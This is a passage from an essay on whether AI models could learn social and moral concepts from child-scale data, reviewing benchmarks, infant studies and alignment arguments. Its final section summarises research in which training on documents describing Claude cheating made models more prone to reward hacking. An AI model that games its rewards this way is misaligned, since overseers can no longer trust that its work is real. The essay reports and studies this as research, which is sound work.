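The experiment provides little evidence about child-scale data, because the networks had learned from thousands of the benchmark's own cartoons, which show no faces, hands or speech, whereas the infants had spent 11 months watching people. Nobody seems to have tried the benchmark on a network trained on headcam video. The network's design also matters. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold found that a video transformer matched the infants more closely, although their error analysis still showed weaknesses. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with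 a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a model with a built-in theory of how agents behave, which it uses to infer each agent's goals. As with the hand-designed readouts for objects, success with this method shows that the concept is useful but not that a learner would acquire it.

### Learning about animacy first

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning*, studied what a learner gains from having the concept of animacy before it learns anything harder. They showed networks sequences of pictures in which an actor went to one of two objects and the objects then swapped places. Animate actors, such as a girl or a dog, next went to the same object, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, went to the same side. The network had to predict whether the actor would go left or right.

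One network received the label "animate" or "inanimate" with each actor, but no explanation of what it meant. The other had to learn the difference from how the actors moved. With 320 training examples, the network with labels reached 100% and the other about 80%. With four times the data, the unlabelled network reached 87%. In a longer version of the task, where actors absent from training first demonstrated their habits, the network with labels scored 100% and the other 65%.

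The labels revealed a lot, because they showed which of two rules each actor would follow. A later, fairer experiment began the sequence with extra frames in which animate actors moved by themselves, so both networks had the information they needed. One network first learned to sort actors into animate and inanimate, from 320 labelled examples, and then learned to predict. Its accuracy again came close to 100%. The other learned only to predict, and its accuracy rose from about 60% to 85% as the researchers gave it more data.

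This is good evidence that animacy is useful to learn early, but weak evidence about whether the concept emerges from child-scale data. The slower network never fully learned to distinguish animate from inanimate things, even though every answer depended on that distinction. Both networks were also built from models pretrained on web data, and they were given icons rather than real scenes.

Web-scale training doesn't guarantee the concept either. Treger and Ullman showed similar videos to 200 adults and eight large models. The table gives some of the results as the percentage who predicted that an animate actor would follow its object and that an inanimate one would repeat its path.

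| Observer | Animate | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |

Claude Opus 4.6 mostly predicted that the actor would repeat its path, whether it was a girl or a ball. It very likely could have explained in words that girls have goals and balls don't, so a model can evidently have a concept in language but fail to apply it to a video. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

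### False beliefs

Psychologists test for the concept of belief with stories in which someone is mistaken. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children under about four usually say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble is, while older children say she will look in the basket.

In *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) turned this and 18 other classic experiments into tests of 11 multiple-choice questions each. Two small language models took the tests, one trained on the BabyLM contest's 10 million words and the other on its 100 million. The table shows how many questions each model got right on the four tests of false belief.

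| Test | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Sally–Anne | 7 | 7 |
| Object moved while someone is away | 4 | 7 |
| Mixed stories about mistaken people | 7 | 9 |
| Whether a person acts on a false belief | 9 | 10 |

The paper doesn't give the number of options per question. If there were two and the questions were independent, a model that guessed would get at least seven of the 11 right about 27% of the time and at least ten about 0.6% of the time. But GPT-5.2 wrote ten of the questions in each test as variations on a single original, so a model that happened to prefer one phrasing could get nearly all of them right or wrong together. This makes the score of 10 out of 11 less impressive. The first two tests in the table rely on the same idea, yet the smaller model got seven right on one and four on the other. Dhole calls the models' grasp of belief fragile rather than absent,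 which is about as much as 11 related questions can support. It could also be absent, since a model might choose the basket only because the story mentions it first.

### Social knowledge in text

EWoK, the test of everyday knowledge, includes several social topics, but small models score too low overall for their results on those topics to be very informative. In *Baby Scale*, models trained on up to 2.8 million tokens from BabyView families scored about 50%, which is chance level.

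Large models show what can be learned from text when there is enough of it. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), they averaged 86% on social interactions and 84% on social properties, but only 67% on physical interactions and 62% on spatial relations. They averaged 68% on the properties of agents, where people scored 98%. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found a similar pattern in LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. When given questions from child psychology, LaMDA answered appropriately on social and moral topics, did no better than chance on questions about other people's minds, and gave answers very unlike children's on cause and effect. The paper suggests that social and moral reasoning may be "rooted more deeply in language" than the rest.

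If so, the concepts most useful for alignment may also be the ones most weakened by training on little text. Headcam video might make up for missing text about jars and lids, but it can't show as easily what counts as a betrayal.

Honesty and politeness have been tested more carefully. In *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) compared small models with children and scored these two rules of conversation separately. Their 2,250 questions covered five rules, and each question had one answer that followed a rule and one that broke it. The children's scores come from a 1996 study of eight children with an average age of six to seven.

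| Learner | Truthful, % | Polite, % |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, 10 million words (average) | 69 | 63 |
| Small models, 100 million words (average) | 74 | 64 |
| OLMo-1B, 3 trillion tokens | 83 | 67 |
| Children | 100 | 93 |

The truthfulness score is the best result here for a concept on the list, but it probably has little to do with honesty. In one of the original items, a person is asked where they live and answers either "in London" or "on the moon". Anyone can reject the second answer because nobody lives on the moon. Recognising a lie requires comparing what the speaker says with what the speaker believes. For example, "I live in London" is a lie when someone who lives in Leeds says it to mislead.

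The politeness items have the opposite problem. For the question "Do you like my dress?", the polite answer is "It's pretty" and the rude one is "I hate it". The test counts the compliment as correct whether or not it is sincere. An AI system that learned this rule perfectly would tell white lies, so alignment requires separate concepts of politeness and honesty, and some way of choosing between them.

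### The one test of moral judgment

Only one published experiment seems to have tested moral judgments in a language model trained on 100 million words or fewer. *Mini Minds* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2023) trained two models on the contest's 10 million words and tested them on ETHICS, a collection of over 130,000 short scenarios. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) built ETHICS from the judgments of paid English speakers, leaving out scenarios on which people disagreed much. A model might have to judge whether someone's reason for deserving a reward is reasonable, as a test of justice, or whether a teacher ought to let students cheat, as a test of duty.

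Proskurina and colleagues further trained their smaller model, with 16 million weights, on labelled ETHICS scenarios. They gave the larger model, with 66 million, only 15 solved examples in its input.

| Topic | Smaller model, extra training, % | Larger model, 15 examples, % | Simple strategy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 64.6 | 50.7 | 50 (guess) |
| Duties | 71.4 | 49.6 | 50 (guess) |
| Virtues | 74.1 | 72.0 | 80 (always say no) |
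| Which event is more pleasant | 69.0 | 50.3 | 50 (guess) |
| Everyday right and wrong | not given | 53.3 | 50 (guess) |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that small models do about as well as much larger ones, and better on justice and virtue. This comparison is probably a mistake. For justice, duties and virtues, Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit only when a model got a whole group of related items right, so guessing scored between 6% and 8%. Proskurina and colleagues appear to have scored each item separately. Otherwise, their results would mean that a model with 16 million weights beat every system in the original study on all three topics. If that model's mistakes on justice were independent, its score of 64.6% on single items would mean about 17% ($0.646^4$) on groups of four, compared with 57% for RoBERTa-large, a web-trained model.

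The virtue scores are also weaker than they look, because both models scored below the 80% that a program would get on single items by always answering "no". Each scenario comes with five character traits, only one of which fits.

Both studies score pleasantness the same way, and the smaller model's 69.0% is close to the 67.9% Hendrycks and colleagues got from a program that averages word meanings and ignores word order. The larger model, which had no extra training, scored near chance on everything except virtues. But models this small can't reliably learn a task from examples in their input, so its low scores don't show that it lacked relevant knowledge.

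The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that moral concepts emerge from 10 million words, but it is too weak to rule this out. No one seems to have tested a network trained on headcam video for concepts of harm, permission or fairness, and no test of these concepts in models trained on 100 million words seems to separate moral judgment from general knowledge.

### What children hear about right and wrong

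Children's surroundings at least contain language from which moral words could be learned. *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations* (Wright and Bartsch, 2008) used CHILDES transcripts to follow two children through the preschool years and found that they already used words such as "good" and "bad" to judge people and behaviour. A sample of two is too small to establish how common such talk is, and headcam recordings probably contain less of it than family life does, because they seldom catch quarrels.

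Children may not need to hear very much. People distinguish between causing a bad outcome and allowing it, and philosophers have wondered how a child could pick this up without being taught. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain it with the same reasoning that tells a child that a word used for three Dalmatians means Dalmatians. Suppose a narrow rule forbids ten kinds of action, such as leaving toys on the stairs, and a broad rule also forbids ten kinds of failure to act, such as walking past toys that someone else has left there. If every violation is equally likely to come up, the chance of seeing $n$ examples that all involve actions is

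$$\left(\tfrac{10}{10}\right)^n=1\ \text{under the narrow rule, and}\ \left(\tfrac{10}{20}\right)^n\ \text{under the broad one.}$$

After five examples, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1. In the study's experiments, adults who saw a few violations of a made-up rule also inferred the narrow version. In the same study's analysis of what parents say to children in CHILDES, nearly all the rebukes concerned something the child had done.

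The argument makes moral learning from scarce data much more plausible, but it assumes that the child can consider both rules, which requires already distinguishing what a person does from what merely happens. It also assumes that the child treats the rebukes as a fair sample, although parents may notice spilt milk more readily than a failure to prevent it. A network that can't yet tell agents from objects couldn't represent the two rules.

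### What infants may start with

If children are born with some moral or social preferences, their success is weaker evidence of what a network could learn from their data. The most famous evidence for such preferences comes from a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom. Infants watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push it down. When offered both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

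ManyBabies 4, a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories, did not find that infants prefer helpers to hinderers. Among 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, about 49% of those who saw the helper and hinderer chose the helper, as expected if they had no preference. The study used videos instead of live puppets, so infants may still have a preference that this version failed to bring out, but an inborn preference for helpers can no longer be considered established.

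The evidence for simpler tendencies is better. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, babies prefer to look at faces and eyes from birth, and within days they turn towards shapes that start moving by themselves. These preferences direct infants' attention to the things they need to see to learn about people, though they aren't moral concepts. Models trained on headcam video get some of this benefit, because the camera points where the child turns its head.

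By about their first birthday, infants also seem to understand one ingredient of harm. In *Dangerous Ground*, infants aged 12 to 15 months watched characters act where they could fall, from different heights, though none ever did. The infants expected the characters to avoid the higher drops. They also judged that a character who risked a high drop to reach something must value it more. In effect, they treated a plan's worth as

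$$\text{reward}-\text{effort}-\text{danger}$$

and could work backwards from the danger to the reward. This is an understanding of what is bad for someone, based on an event that never happened. It falls well short of knowing that it would be wrong to push them. Nor does it show where the understanding came from, as a one-year-old has had plenty of time to fall off things.

### Two views of how people come to have values

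Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed an account of human motivation called shard theory, take people as proof that general-purpose learning can produce values. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that evolution can't have hardwired concern for one's family, because each brain learns its own concept of "family" and stores it in a different place, which the genome can't specify in advance. The genome also has only about three billion letters, while an adult brain has many trillions of connections. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Pope and Turner suggest that the genome supplies simple rewards, such as one for tasting sugar, and that each reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. A toddler who keeps getting juice learns to want it, and many such episodes produce more complicated values. If a child can develop values this way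 from a few years of experience, a machine shouldn't need internet-scale data to do the same.

Steven Byrnes agrees that the brain learns most of its concepts from scratch. But in his series on brain-like AI (2022), he argues that older parts of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain inborn social drives that play a large part in turning experience into human values. An AI system without such drives could grow up in a loving family and learn exactly what kindness is without caring about it. A comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes instincts, which determine what people are motivated to do, from concepts, which determine how they categorise the world. For example, people have concepts of perfect selfishness and perfect altruism, but almost nobody lives by either.

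The two accounts disagree less than they seem to about networks trained on headcam video. Turner and Pope's account also depends on rewards, and a network that predicts frames or matches words to pictures gets no reward resembling a taste of juice. On either account, passive video could at best teach the network concepts of harm and fairness, and someone would have to design rewards for it to develop values. The accounts disagree mainly about how complicated those rewards need to be, which no experiment on child-scale data has tested.

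Byrnes's view could also mean that a network would form different concepts from people's. If people group injuries, insults and broken promises together because all of them hurt, a learner that can't be hurt might group events differently, for example by putting an injection with an assault because both make a child cry. Another comment on the same essay suggests that "good" may be common to human cultures because people are social primates who cooperate with non-relatives, and that intelligent creatures with the social life of ants might not share it. A network trained on human families would at least observe the results of that history, but it is unknown whether observing them is enough to learn the concept.

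### Having a concept and acting on it

Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how alignment could be fairly easy if a network learned what people mean by harm. In this scenario, a system first learns to predict the world from unlabelled data, and it forms a concept of human values because they help predict what people do. Its developers then train it on a modest number of examples of good and bad behaviour. The training uses the existing concept, which already fits the examples, instead of building a new one.

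CVCL, the network that learned words from Sam's recordings, needed only a modest number of examples to name categories it had already formed, which is promising for this plan. But it attached some names, such as "hand", to the wrong thing, and the plan could fail in the same way. Wentworth recognises this danger. Because human judgments contain mistakes, a system might fit them best by learning what its raters tend to approve of rather than what is good.

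*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) raises a more basic problem than bad labels: people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, many of which nobody can observe directly. Someone who wants her friend to be happy wants more than to see him smile. For an AI system to pursue what she wants, something in its picture of the world has to correspond to his happiness, and its designers have to find it. Natural latents would help, because two learners who share one can translate between their versions of it. Wentworth is at least 85% confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values themselves are.

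A concept that matches people's judgments nearly all the time may still be unsafe to act on. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to score how pleasant events are, and it ranked about 80% of pairs as people did. But it also scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and everyone on Earth dying above being in a severe car accident. Such errors matter little when the model is sorting ordinary scenarios, but they become a serious problem when a system searches for whatever scores highest, because the search will tend to find them.

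*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies this worry to Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model whose behaviour led some people to think that training had found a general concept of goodness. If the concept is natural in the strong sense, it should still work when a powerful system relies on it. If it depends on the details of how the model learned, the model's idea of goodness and people's may agree in every case tested so far but differ under strong optimisation. The essay leaves open which is true. Child-scale networks provide little evidence on this yet, since their concepts of ordinary objects already fail when the objects appear on a plain background.

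### Leaving out the internet

The internet text that models learn from includes many stories in which AI systems deceive people or turn on them. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about whether Claude cheats on its tasks. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but models trained on those that described Claude as cheating became more likely to seek rewards. Anthropic's usual post-training removed the most serious behaviour.

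*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data that varied in what it said about AI. Adding many documents in which AI systems behave well reduced the share of test questions on which the model chose a harmful action from 45% to 9%. Removing discussion of AI also lowered this share, but much less. Later training narrowed the differences but didn't eliminate them.

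A model trained on a child's quantity of text would have read few such stories, or none if its developers also left out films. This is an advantage, and small models are also cheap to retrain on different text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using them this way to find methods of removing social bias during pretraining.

A model loses much more than it gains from being limited to child-scale text. If it has too little text to learn that a jar without its lid is open, it will not understand fraud, consent or most of the ways one person can harm another. Exposure to bad behaviour can also help a model, and one trained without examples of cruelty may be worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive web forum, to a model's training text led the model to represent toxicity more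 distinctly. The researchers could then suppress toxicity more effectively than in a model trained on cleaner text.

The results on AI stories also weaken the case for shrinking the data, because the largest improvement came from adding text. A developer worried about what a model reads can remove particular documents, or add others that outnumber them, and still keep the trillions of other words that help the model learn what people care about.
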